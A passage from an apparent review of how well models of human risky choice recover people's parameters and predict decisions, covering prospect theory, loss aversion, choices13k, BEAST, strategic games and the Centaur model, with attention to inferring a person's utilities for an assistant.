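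Other pairs of parameters in prospect theory behave the same way. If a falls from 0.88 to 0.5, the value of $100 shrinks from 58 to 10, so β has to rise roughly sixfold to keep choices between amounts of that size as consistent as before. In *Structural parameter interdependencies in computational models of cognition*, Krefeld-Schwalb, Pachur and Scheibehenne trace strong correlations like this one to the structure of the models, which combine a value function that has free parameters with a choice rule that adds another. Broomell and Bhatia raised the same problem earlier, in *Parameter recovery for decision modeling using choice data* (2014).

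An analyst can look for such trade-offs before running any simulations. *Diagnosing pervasive issues with parameter estimation* proposes measuring how much a model's predictions change when its parameters change, and applies the method to prospect theory. It finds that some parameter values are easier to recover than others, and that these differences depend on the experimental design.

### The accept-reject task

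Many studies of loss aversion ask only about coin flips with one gain and one loss, usually between 64 and 256 of them, and people accept or refuse each one. Walasek and Stewart, in *You Cannot Accurately Estimate An Individual’s Loss Aversion Using An Accept-Reject Task*, tested how well this design recovers λ. They fixed the curvature at 1, since the task can't separate it from λ, and added a bias term for a person's general willingness to accept:

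log-odds of accepting = bias + s × (gain − λ × loss)

Here s combines the consistency of choice with the decision weight of a 50% chance. On a graph of losses against gains, a straight line separates the coin flips a person tends to accept from those they tend to refuse. λ determines how steep the line is, and the bias shifts it up or down. Tilting the line around its middle moves only a few flips to the other side, so a wrong λ with a compensating bias fits almost as well as the true values.

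In the first simulation, each chooser answered 100 questions with gains and losses from $2 to $20. When the true λ was 2.25, the estimate fell below 1.99 in 30% of cases and rose above 2.62 in another 30%. Estimates of the share of flips that a person accepts were almost perfect, but that share doesn't predict what the person would do with a different range of gains and losses.

A second simulation used a typical participant from an earlier experiment, whose λ was 1.26. With 64 questions, the middle half of the estimates spanned 0.21. With 640 questions, it still spanned 0.07, which Walasek and Stewart regard as poor. That judgment seems harsh, and the "cannot" in their title is stronger than this result supports. But few people would answer 640 questions about coin flips, and the first simulation shows that the errors grow with λ.

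Errors of this size can ruin a study of individual differences. Walasek and Stewart assumed a true correlation of 0.65 between people's λ and a measure of their brain activity, and simulated studies of 15 to 35 participants. The median correlation in these studies was 0.10. Averages are much less affected, because individual errors largely cancel. In the second simulation, the mean λ of 50 participants answering 64 questions each would have a standard error of about 0.02.

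Leaving out the bias would make λ easier to estimate, but when Walasek and Stewart did this with real participants' choices, the fit became significantly worse for 15% to 48% of participants, depending on the experiment. The bias may partly reflect a preference for leaving things as they are, since people are more willing to choose a gamble over a sure $0 than to "accept" the same gamble.

### Pooling and retesting

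Hierarchical estimation, which pulls individual estimates towards the group average, is the usual remedy for weak data. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011) tested it in a recovery study in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*. It recovered the true parameters somewhat more accurately than fitting each person separately by maximum likelihood, and its estimates varied less. However, as Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014) point out in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, the simulated people all had identical parameters. This favours a method that pulls estimates towards the average.

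Nilsson and colleagues also found that prospect theory can produce loss aversion even when λ is 1, if gains and losses have separate curvatures. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for gains and 0.9 for losses. Winning $100 then has a value of 40 and losing $100 a value of −63, although a λ of 1 by itself indicates no loss aversion. Expressing the same preferences in cents changes λ to 0.63, so λ depends on the currency unit. Analysts commonly avoid this by setting the two exponents equal.

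Scheibehenne and Pachur tested pooling on data that Glöckner and Pachur had collected from 64 people. Each participant made 138 choices between gambles and another 138 a week later, with 38 problems appearing in both sessions. Scheibehenne and Pachur fitted a version of prospect theory with seven parameters per person. Hierarchical estimation brought the estimates from the two sessions closer together than separate fits did, and new choices had a higher likelihood under the model. But it did not improve the correlation between people's first and second estimates, or a second measure of predictive accuracy.

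These results are compatible. Suppose two people have λ estimates of 1 and 3 in the first week and 3 and 1 in the second. Moving every estimate halfway to the average of 2 gives 1.5 and 2.5, then 2.5 and 1.5. This halves the change from week to week, but the order of the two people still reverses. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute the mixed results to strong correlations between parameters, which make single parameters hard to interpret and can pull estimates very strongly towards the group. *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, by contrast, reports significant improvements in the reliability of individual estimates.

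Newer versions are more flexible and use data from the whole group to constrain each person's parameter estimates. *Flexible estimation of parametric prospect models using hierarchical Bayesian methods* (2025) presents a hierarchical model in which choice noise can differ between gambles with only gains, only losses, or both. The model also allows for each person to be risk-seeking when a mixed gamble has low stakes.

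### What is known about the average λ

The average λ is easier to establish than one person's. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles, reported between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.820 and 2.102. Few features of the studies' designs correlated substantially with the estimates.

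Other estimates are lower. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares the result with two earlier meta-analyses. One covered 17 studies of gambles and found a λ of 1.31, and the other covered 33 studies of consumers' brand choices and found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports values between 1.25 and 1.45 from experiments with hypothetical gambles.

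An assistant could use such a mean as a starting point for somebody it knows nothing about. But the narrow interval describes uncertainty about the mean, not how much people differ. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) measured attitudes to losses in three representative surveys of 3,000 Americans in total. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that lose money on average. An assistant that gave everyone a λ of 1.955 would refuse such gambles on behalf of people who want them.

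The questions also affect the estimates. Walasek and Stewart (2018), in *Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses*, build on their earlier finding that loss aversion in the accept-reject task can disappear or reverse when the experimenter changes the range of gains and losses. If λ depends partly on the list of questions, a precise estimate from one list may still be wrong for the next decision.

### Do learning rates carry over between tasks?

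Learning parameters can be recovered very well within a task. In *How the self-concept structures social role learning* (2025), the learning rates refitted to 200 simulated datasets correlated at 0.948 with the true rates. But an assistant needs parameters that still apply when the person switches to another task.

*The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (Eckstein, Master and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 291 people aged 8 to 30 did three learning tasks in one session. In the first, participants used feedback that was sometimes misleading to learn which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. In the second, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the better box changed without warning. In the third, they used feedback that was always correct to learn which of three buttons went with each picture.

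The same people had an average learning rate for good outcomes of 0.22 in the butterfly task, 0.77 in the box task and 0.07 in the button task. Parameter values differed more between tasks than between people within a task. People's rankings were somewhat more consistent. Those with a high learning rate or noisy choices in the butterfly task tended to show the same pattern in each of the other two tasks, but their values in the box and button tasks did not predict each other. For bad outcomes, the learning rates in those two tasks had a weak negative relationship that narrowly missed statistical significance.

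Weak data could have produced the same pattern, so Eckstein and colleagues ran a recovery study. They simulated agents that used identical parameters in all three tasks and analysed their choices in the same way as the human ones. In the simulated data, every parameter predicted its counterparts in the other tasks. For most parameters and pairs of tasks, the human correlations were significantly lower than the simulated ones.

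Much of the difference reflects the demands of the tasks, since fast learning helps when the better box keeps moving. The model for the button task also includes a working memory, which may account for some of the quick learning that η represents elsewhere. Either way, an analyst cannot measure η once and treat it as a fixed trait. If an analyst used η = 0.77 from the box task when the true value was 0.07, with β unchanged, a reward inferred from the response to a first payoff would be one eleventh of its real size.

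### What to do when recovery fails

The first remedy is to change the questions to ones where the predicted answer depends on which of the plausible parameter values is correct. In the coin-flip example, if the curvature lies between 0.5 and 1, a 50% chance of $200 is worth between $50 and $100 to her. Comparing it with a sure $20 or a sure $150 would not help to estimate the curvature, because the predicted choice is the same for every value in that range. Comparing it with a sure $75 splits the range. If she takes the $75, her curvature is below about 0.7, and the next question can use a smaller sum.

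Adaptive designs automate this by choosing each question based on the answers so far, and need far fewer questions than a fixed list. Walasek and Stewart object that estimates depend on the questions, so people who answered different questions are no longer comparable. This objection is serious for a study that correlates λ with brain activity, but less serious for an assistant that serves one person.

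Sometimes recovering the parameters requires a different kind of question. *Adding risky choices*, a report from a personal research project, starts from a model that recovered choice sensitivity well but whose utility estimates improved more slowly as the sample grew. This is a problem for an AI system, which needs the utilities most. The report proposes adding gambles with known probabilities, which measure utilities more directly as long as the person doesn't distort the probabilities.

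If the data already exist, the analyst can fix a parameter or drop it. In the coin-flip example, setting a to 1 makes λ = 2 the only answer, but λ is then the ratio of gain to loss at which the woman is indifferent, which includes the effect of any curvature. This does no harm as long as the assistant deals only with that kind of flip. A milder alternative is to pool data across people, which works best for people who resemble the group.

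The remaining option is to keep the full posterior, with its correlations, instead of a single best estimate. An assistant can then check whether all the plausible parameter values lead to the same decision. If half the probability is on a = 1 with λ = 2 and half on a = 0.5 with λ = 1.41, the assistant can safely decide about more flips like the first one, but the two pairs of values lead to different decisions about the sure $80.

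Averaging the utilities doesn't settle that disagreement, because the result depends on the scale chosen for each hypothesis. If $200 has a utility of 1 under both hypotheses, the average utility is 0.52 for the sure $80 and 0.50 for the gamble. If $80 has a utility of 1 under both instead, the averages are 1 for the sure $80 and 1.02 for the gamble, so the gamble becomes the better choice. The assistant would do better to ask her which she prefers, since that question also best distinguishes the hypotheses.

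## Training on thousands of gambles at once

Parameter recovery studies assume the model's formula is correct. Testing the formula requires choices across a wide range of gambles, and for decades researchers had data on relatively few. Influential papers relied on a few dozen choice problems, and even the largest dataset had fewer than 300.

*Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) released more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 problems, a dataset now called choices13k. *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) compared theories of risky choice on 9,831 of these problems.

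Each problem offers two gambles, with the prizes and probabilities stated as numbers. The participants were 14,711 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job marketplace. Each faced 20 problems and made ten choices in each, in two blocks of five. They earned $0.75 plus a bonus that depended on one randomly selected choice. The models have to predict the share of choices that went to each gamble, averaged over the about 20 people who saw the problem.

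Peterson and colleagues analysed only the choices people made with feedback on how the gambles turned out. In theory, feedback shouldn't matter to someone who already knows the odds. But Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) note in *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences* that earlier experiments have generally found that it changes how much risk people take. A utility curve fitted to choices13k may therefore include some effects of feedback.

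### Removing constraints one at a time

An analyst with only a few hundred problems has to assume a formula for a curve, such as x^a, and estimate its exponent, but with thousands of problems a neural network can learn the whole curve. Peterson and colleagues call these models differentiable decision theories. Each keeps the structure of a classic theory but replaces its formulas with small networks, and training adjusts the networks step by step to reduce prediction error.

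They started with a tightly constrained model and relaxed it in stages. In the formulas below, x stands for a payoff and p for its probability:

learned utility: V(A) = Σ u(x) × p
learned utility and weighting: V(A) = Σ u(x) × w(p)
free value for each gamble: V(A) = f(all payoffs and probabilities in A)
free function of both gambles: P(choose A) = g(all payoffs and probabilities in A and B)

The models that compute a value V turn it into a choice probability with the softmax rule. Peterson and colleagues trained every model on up to about 9,000 problems and tested it on about 1,000 others, so a flexible model could not do well by memorising the answers.

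The model that learned only a utility curve predicted the majority choice in 81.41% of problems, and a quarter of the data was enough to learn the curve. The curve looks much like the ones theorists had proposed, flattening as amounts grow and differing between gains and losses, but it predicted choices better than any of their formulas.

Learning a probability weighting function as well raised agreement to 82.33%. The learned function overweights low and medium probabilities, though much less than in classic studies. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to their wider range of problems. The cumulative version of prospect theory, which weights outcomes by rank, predicted better than the simpler version when the training set was as small as those of earlier experiments, but slightly worse with the full dataset.

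Giving each gamble a free value reduced the prediction error by more than the weighting function had. The largest improvement came from the free function of both gambles, which agreed with the majority in 84.81% of problems, 34 more per 1,000 than a learned utility curve alone. No model could reach 100%, because when opinion is evenly split, the majority among 20 people depends partly on chance.

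The most important result for value learning is that, in the model that predicts best, the value of one gamble can depend on the other. An analyst can plot the utility curve from either of the first two models and give it to an AI system, but the free function of both gambles has no single utility curve. A later section covers attempts to extract utilities from such models.

### A mixture of two utility curves

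To find out what the free network had learned, Peterson and colleagues went back to the formula Σ u(x) × w(p) and let u and w vary with different parts of the problem. Predictions improved a great deal when a payoff's utility could depend on the payoffs in both gambles, but barely improved when it could depend only on the other payoffs in the same gamble. Adding information about the probabilities gave only a marginal further improvement.

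They also looked for the problems where simpler theories did worst. Many contained a dominated gamble, one whose outcomes are all worse than the other's. Others offered a choice between a likely loss and a very uncertain gamble.

These results led to a model called the mixture of theories. It has two utility curves, one that treats gains and losses symmetrically and one with loss aversion. It also has two weighting functions, one that leaves probabilities unchanged and one that overweights small ones. For each problem, one small network takes both gambles as input and sets how to blend the two utility curves, and another does the same for the weighting functions. If one gamble dominates the other, the model instead predicts a fixed probability, learned from the data, that people will pick the worse gamble.

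The mixture matched the majority's choice in 84.15% of problems, nearly as often as the free network, and it needed less data. The largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread of payoffs best predicted which utility curve it used.

Suppose the symmetric curve values every dollar at 1, and the loss-averse curve is the same except that it doubles losses. Take a coin flip that wins $30 or loses $20. When the flip is offered with one alternative, the model might put a weight of 0.2 on the loss-averse curve. The $20 loss then has a utility of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−40) = −24, and the flip has an expected utility of 3. With another alternative, the weight might be 0.8. The loss then has a utility of −36, and the same flip has an expected utility of −3. An analyst who needs to know how bad losing $20 is for this person therefore gets two answers, −24 and −36.

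When modeling one person, an analyst loses little accuracy by using prospect theory, which has a single utility curve, instead of the mixture. Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to some of each participant's choices and tested it on the rest. Its average squared error was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best parametric version of prospect theory. These correspond to typical errors of about 24 and 25 percentage points in the predicted probability.

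The mixture is easy to interpret because its designers built it from familiar parts. Converting a finished network into something equally readable may be much harder. Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths (2024), in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*, give the example of a rule to buy a car if it has more than a certain number of the features on a list. Working out from examples which features are on the list can be computationally intractable, even when it is easy to find a less readable rule that puts an arbitrary weight on every feature and predicts just as well. This is a worst-case result, and nobody has shown that it applies to human choices between gambles.

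### Does the alternative change what people want?

Reichman and colleagues summarise the 2021 result as a version of prospect theory in which loss aversion and probability weighting depend on context. If that is literally true, a person has no fixed utilities to recover. But a network could need information about both gambles even if everyone's utilities were fixed.

One possible reason is that the network predicts averages. Suppose a third of people rank three gambles in the order A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are stable, but no fixed values for A, B and C can reproduce all three majorities, so a network trained on the pooled choices has to let the value of A depend on the alternative. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation,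 because Peterson and colleagues found similar results when they evaluated the models on individual participants in a second dataset of 1,000 problems.

Alternatively, people may choose more carefully in some problems than in others. The scale of the utilities can't be separated from β using choices alone, so a model whose utilities may change with the problem can also fit a person whose utility curve never changes but who makes more mistakes when the comparison is difficult. This person falls into the same class in the hierarchy of models as someone whose utilities do change, so the better fit of that class doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters a great deal because an AI system could safely use a single utility curve for the person whose curve never changes.

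### BEAST and the prediction competitions

Context also matters in a psychological model that came from a different line of research. BEAST, short for Best Estimate and Sampling Tools, assumes that people compare average payoffs and then imagine a few ways in which things might turn out. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, write its rule for choosing A over B as

(EV_A − EV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

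EV is a gamble's average payoff in money, ST is the average of the outcomes the person imagines, and e is random noise, which is zero if one gamble dominates the other. The person draws each imagined outcome with one of four sampling tools:

- The unbiased tool uses the stated probabilities.
- The uniform tool ignores them and treats every payoff as equally likely.
- The pessimistic tool picks the worst payoff.
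- The sign tool registers only whether the payoff is a gain or a loss.

Suppose someone compares a 5% chance of $100 with a sure $8 and imagines one outcome. The difference in average payoffs is 5 − 8 = −3. If they imagine winning, the total is −3 + (100 − 8) = 89, and they take the gamble. If they imagine winning nothing, the total is −3 + (0 − 8) = −11, and they take the $8. Without noise, they take the gamble 5% of the time with the unbiased tool and 50% of the time with the uniform tool. BEAST can therefore produce overweighting of small chances without a weighting function.

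The model has no utility curve. The person imagines outcomes for both gambles with the same sampling tool, so good luck in one tends to go with good luck in the other. The comparison therefore reflects how much they would regret picking the wrong gamble, which depends on the pair. If all of this sampling is error, the only preference left in the model is for the highest average payoff, and everybody has it. Prospect theory, by contrast, lets people differ in how much they value extra money.

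Two open competitions made BEAST prominent. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 competition, CPC18. Teams received people's choices in 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 new ones. The problems included gambles with unknown odds and repeated choices with feedback. The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people whose choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does.

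Twenty teams entered a model. The winner, a hybrid, scored 23.7. It gave a machine-learning algorithm both BEAST's predictions and features based on BEAST's psychological mechanisms. The runner-up was based heavily on BEAST and used no machine learning. It scored 22.7, which was not significantly different from the winner's score. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th, with 15.2.

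In the problems that prospect theory was designed for, with known odds and no feedback, BEAST had a squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for a version of cumulative prospect theory with choice noise. The comparison was not quite even, because BEAST's parameters came from a larger set of problems. BEAST's popularity with the entrants is weak evidence in its favour, because three of its developers were among the organisers, who gave every team a version of the model as a baseline. Its accuracy is better evidence, because the organisers published the test choices only after the deadline.

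Prospect theory does better in other comparisons. In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia tested 58 models on 19 datasets, and a variant of cumulative prospect theory predicted individuals' choices best. They left out BEAST because it predicts by simulation, which makes it hard to fit to one person. Agassi and Plonsky added it and found that prospect theory still excelled on problems that researchers had constructed systematically. BEAST matched or beat it when the problems were randomly selected and the models had to predict the choices of people outside the training data. An assistant that has data on its user's past choices is closer to the setting where prospect theory does well.

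### Noise in the online choices

The competition datasets come from laboratory experiments with students, so they can show whether the patterns in choices13k hold elsewhere. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on one dataset and tested them on another. They first trained their networks on artificial choices generated by BEAST. Bourgin and colleagues had introduced this technique to make up for a lack of human data. They then continued training the networks on real choices from either choices13k or CPC15, the 150-problem dataset from the 2015 competition.

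The table gives the squared error, multiplied by 100, on problems held back from training.

| Model | CPC15 (laboratory) | CPC18 (laboratory) | choices13k (online) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on CPC15 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 2.77 |
| Network trained on choices13k | 1.38 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| Network trained on CPC15, with added noise | 1.43 | 1.48 | 1.53 |

Each network predicts well in the setting it was trained on and much worse in the other. The laboratory network's typical error rises from about 7 percentage points to about 17 when it predicts the online choices. The network trained on choices13k does poorly on the smaller datasets even though it was trained on far more data. Thomas and colleagues take this as a sign of dataset bias, a systematic difference between the datasets that a model learns along with the behaviour of interest.

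The difference shows most clearly when one gamble dominates the other. Thomas and colleagues use a slightly broader definition of dominance than "every outcome is better":

| Gamble | $12 | $14 | $90 | $96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | – | 90% |
| B | 10% | – | 5% | 85% |

For any amount of money, A is at least as likely as B to pay that much or more. Anyone who prefers more money to less should choose A, whatever the shape of their utility curve, so a choice of B is almost certainly an error. In 95% of such problems in the laboratory, participants chose the dominating gamble 84% to 100% of the time. Online, the range was 62% to 97%.

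Thomas and colleagues suspected that the online participants were simply noisier than the laboratory participants. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the laboratory network's predictions. The version that fits choices13k best assumes that 27.6% of people pick at random and multiplies the log-odds for everyone else by 0.62. If the network predicts that 95% of people will choose a gamble, the multiplication reduces this to 86%, and including the people who pick at random reduces it to 76%. With both adjustments, the error on choices13k falls from 2.77 to 1.53, but the predictions for the laboratory data get worse.

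The two kinds of noise affect inferred utilities differently. Multiplying everyone's log-odds by 0.62 is the same as lowering β, so it preserves the relative sizes of the utility gaps, but guessing distorts them. Suppose two pairs of options have log-odds of 1 and 3 among people who don't guess, so one utility gap is three times the other. If 27.6% of people guess, the pooled log-odds are 0.70 and 1.57, and the larger gap appears to be only 2.3 times the smaller. An analyst who leaves out the guessing will infer a utility curve that flattens too soon.

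The noise also weakens the case for the mixture of theories. One gamble dominates the other in 16% of choices13k problems, and the mixture has a special rule for these problems. Part of its advantage may therefore come from describing careless online choices. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with new participants, but also recruited them online.

Laboratory choices are not necessarily closer to what people want. Laboratory participants often fail attention checks, and in one study Mechanical Turk workers did better on such a check. The laboratory and online settings also differ in population and payment. Thomas and colleagues did not repeat the original analysis exactly, because they included the problems with unknown odds or no feedback that Peterson and colleagues had left out. Their results show that choice patterns depend on the setting, but they do not show that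 the context effects are an artefact.

Adding theory appears to help a model predict choices in new settings. In the published version of their competition study, Plonsky and colleagues (2025) report that the winning hybrid, now called BEAST-GB, predicted choices in two large datasets more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data. It also predicted behaviour in new experimental settings better than direct extrapolation from choices in other settings. This weakens the idea that enough data makes psychological theory unnecessary, although the theory that helped has no utility curve.

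The benefit may be limited to gambles described in numbers. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tried several ways of adding BEAST to models that predict choices between gambles described only in words. One was to train the models first on 20,000 choices between numerical gambles, labelled by BEAST. Models without behavioural theory were better at predicting choices between the gambles described in words.

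### Consistency that varies from game to game

A similar study of strategic games gives some support to the idea that context changes how carefully people choose rather than what they want. For *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. In each game, two players simultaneously chose between two options, and each player's points depended on both choices. Each of the 4,673 participants played 20 different games, with a new opponent every time and no feedback.

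In one game, for example, option A earns the player 17 or 30 points and option B earns 34 or 15, depending on what the opponent does. A player who thinks the opponent's two moves are equally likely expects 23.5 points from A and 24.5 from B. A more sophisticated player first works out what the opponent is likely to do.

Zhu and colleagues scored each model on a scale from 0% (random prediction) to 100% (the accuracy of an unconstrained neural network). The Nash equilibrium, in which both players respond perfectly to each other, scored 22%. A model with simple beliefs about the opponent, softmax noise and risk aversion scored 82%. Letting a network set the player's β separately for each game raised this to 91%. A model with two steps of reasoning about the opponent, in which the consistency the player expected of the opponent also varied by game, scored 96%. Letting the number of reasoning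 steps vary as well added only one percentage point.

Each of these models except the Nash equilibrium has a single risk-aversion parameter, so it uses the same utility curve in every game. In this dataset, a model with one utility curve can achieve almost all of an unconstrained network's accuracy, as long as β can vary. But the games test the curve only weakly, because every payoff was a gain of between 1 and 50 points, and a point was worth one cent. Without losses, the games couldn't show whether people dislike losses more than they like gains.

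Zhu and colleagues then looked for the features of games that make people less consistent. These include the number of reasoning steps a game requires, how difficult the trade-offs between the options are, and how much the payoffs vary. They combined the features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with about 1,000 new participants. People took longer over games with higher complexity scores (correlation 0.23) and were less sure they had chosen well (0.24). These correlations are weak, but the index can be calculated before anyone plays the game.

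If such an index also worked for other decisions, an AI system could use it to judge how much to learn from each choice. Suppose the system is unsure whether someone prefers A to B or B to A, with a difference of one unit of utility either way. If β is 2, seeing the person choose A multiplies the odds that they prefer A by exp(2), or about 7.4. If the decision is hard and β is 0.5, the same choice multiplies the odds by only about 1.6. A system that assumed a β of 2 for every choice would infer far too much from the hard ones.

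## Training one model on many kinds of experiment

Networks trained on gambles or simple games predict choices only in tasks of the same form. Prospect theory is similarly limited because it doesn't describe how people learn from payoffs, as is Q-learning because it doesn't describe how they react to stated odds. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all these tasks with one model, Centaur, which predicts people's responses in any experiment that can be written out as text.

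### From experiments to text

Binz and colleagues gathered the data from 160 experiments and rewrote each experiment as text by hand. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Besides gambles and bandit tasks, it includes tasks that involve remembering items, sorting objects into categories and planning several steps ahead. Each transcript records one participant's whole session, including the instructions and, for each trial, what the participant saw, how they responded and any feedback they received.

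The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained to predict text. Binz and colleagues left those parameters unchanged and added small adapters, which they trained on Psych-101. In each layer of the network, an adapter adds a correction to the usual output:

output = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the layer's input, W is its original table of numbers, L₁ and L₂ are much smaller tables, and α sets the size of the correction. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would hold 64 million numbers. L₁ and L₂ would together hold 128,000 at the width Binz and colleagues used, which was 8. In total, the adapters added roughly 100 million parameters, an increase of 0.15%.

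This extra training, called fine-tuning, penalized only errors in predicting the participants' responses. Centaur therefore learned to predict what people chose, not how the instructions were worded or which gamble paid out.

### Centaur against the task-specific models

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They compared it with 14 task-specific models from psychology and statistics. For gambles, they used a version of prospect theory in which the decision weight is a linear function of the probability. For most bandit tasks, they used Q-learning with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected, a tendency to repeat the last choice, and a term for how often the person had already chosen each option.

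The score is the average of −log P(observed response), so lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur scored 0.44 overall, the task-specific models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of 64% to the response the person made, compared with 57% for the task-specific models.

The table shows some of the scores that Binz, Akata and colleagues list in *Centaur* (2024), the preprint of the same paper.

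| Experiment | Task-specific model | Llama | Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| choices13k (gambles) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| CPC18 (gambles) | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Two-armed bandit | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Four-armed bandit with drifting payoffs | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Horizon task (two-armed bandit) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

The published paper reports that Centaur won in all but one experiment. The preprint's table contains two exceptions, the horizon task and a task about judging grammar.

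Prospect theory's scores are surprisingly poor. A score of 0.66 corresponds to a typical probability of 52%, hardly better than tossing a coin. One likely reason is that Binz and colleagues estimated a single set of parameters for all participants, whereas Centaur's input includes everything the participant has done so far in the session.

Suppose half the participants accept every coin flip and the other half refuse every one. A model with one λ for everybody has to predict a 50% chance of acceptance each time, so it scores 0.69. A model that uses the first answer can predict all the later ones without a better theory of risk. Prospect theory would improve in the same way if the analyst re-estimated λ after each choice.

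A further test in the preprint supports this explanation. Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each response independently of the others in choices13k and in an experiment on choosing between money now and money later, and it did only about as well as the task-specific models. In another experiment, on choosing products from expert ratings, they did fit parameters to each participant, and a short formula matched Centaur. An analyst deciding whether to use a pooled model for one person should therefore compare it with a parametric model fitted to that person.

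### Tasks outside the training data

Centaur also predicted behaviour in experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the two-step task, in which a first choice usually leads to a particular place and a second choice there may earn a reward. The versions in Psych-101 are about spaceships, and the new one was about magic carpets. Binz and colleagues report a score of 0.51 for Centaur, where lower is better, compared with 0.61 for a task-specific model and 0.63 for Llama.

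The gap was wider in a bandit task with three options, where Centaur scored 0.42 and the task-specific model 0.98. Random guessing would score 1.10. The task-specific model did badly partly because its parameters came from the horizon task, the most similar experiment in the training data. Eckstein and colleagues had already found that learning rates differ greatly between tasks, so this result is a better test of reusing parameters than of the formula.

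In a third test, people answered logic questions based on a law school admission test. Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92. Binz and colleagues had no task-specific model to compare them with, because nothing in the training data resembled the task closely enough.

As a predictive check, the researchers also had Centaur play some tasks by itself, adding its own responses to the transcript. In the horizon task, Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, close to the participants' 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as they did.

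### A larger dataset and what assistant training does

In 2026, many of the same researchers released Psych-201, which contains 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare language models before and after post-training. Post-training turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons step by step or handles images.

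Post-training made the models worse at predicting people. Binz and colleagues measure the change with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average decline was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that handle images. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, so these are very small, but they appeared in nearly every comparison. They are also growing. In the Qwen family, the decline from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the versions without post-training kept getting better at predicting people.

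Assistants may match human behaviour less well partly because their answers are more predictable and so miss its randomness. This can't be the whole cause, because greater predictability alone would not change how often an assistant's most probable answer matches people's answers, and that also fell. The loss was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct reasoning overwrites the human errors that the original model had picked up from text.

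This could mislead an analyst who uses a chatbot to model human choices. Suppose a person picks the worse of two savings plans because of an arithmetic mistake. If the chatbot predicts choices as though people always do the arithmetic correctly, the analyst has to attribute the choice to a preference, such as liking the plan's provider.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether a description of the participant helps. They put a short interview before each transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire results where available. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 and stayed small even in experiments on child development, where age is known to matter. The transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses, so the test measures only what a description adds to them. A description might help more with someone's first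 choice.

Further training can also improve the fit to human behaviour, as it did for Centaur. On Psych-201 tasks that were new to Centaur, its predictions improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5.

### The dispute over shortcuts

A model's accuracy doesn't show what information its predictions depend on. Suppose someone has chosen the left slot machine nine times in a row. One model might predict a tenth left choice because the left machine has paid more, and another because people tend to repeat themselves. Their predictions would differ if the right machine began to pay ten times as much. Only the first model could help an assistant infer what a payoff is worth to the person, because the second doesn't take payoffs into account.

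Several critics argue that Centaur is closer to the second model. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, cut the transcripts down to the sequence of past choices and found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy. In *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, Liu and Ding removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or gave misleading instructions. Removing the instructions reduced accuracy only slightly, and they conclude that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. Each paper covers only four experiments.

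Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* describes Liu and Ding's criticism as a claim that Centaur overfitted, meaning it memorised its training data. Centaur never trained on the new participants' responses, so memorisation can't explain its results on them. Those results could come from a shortcut that relies on participants repeating themselves, since new participants do this too.

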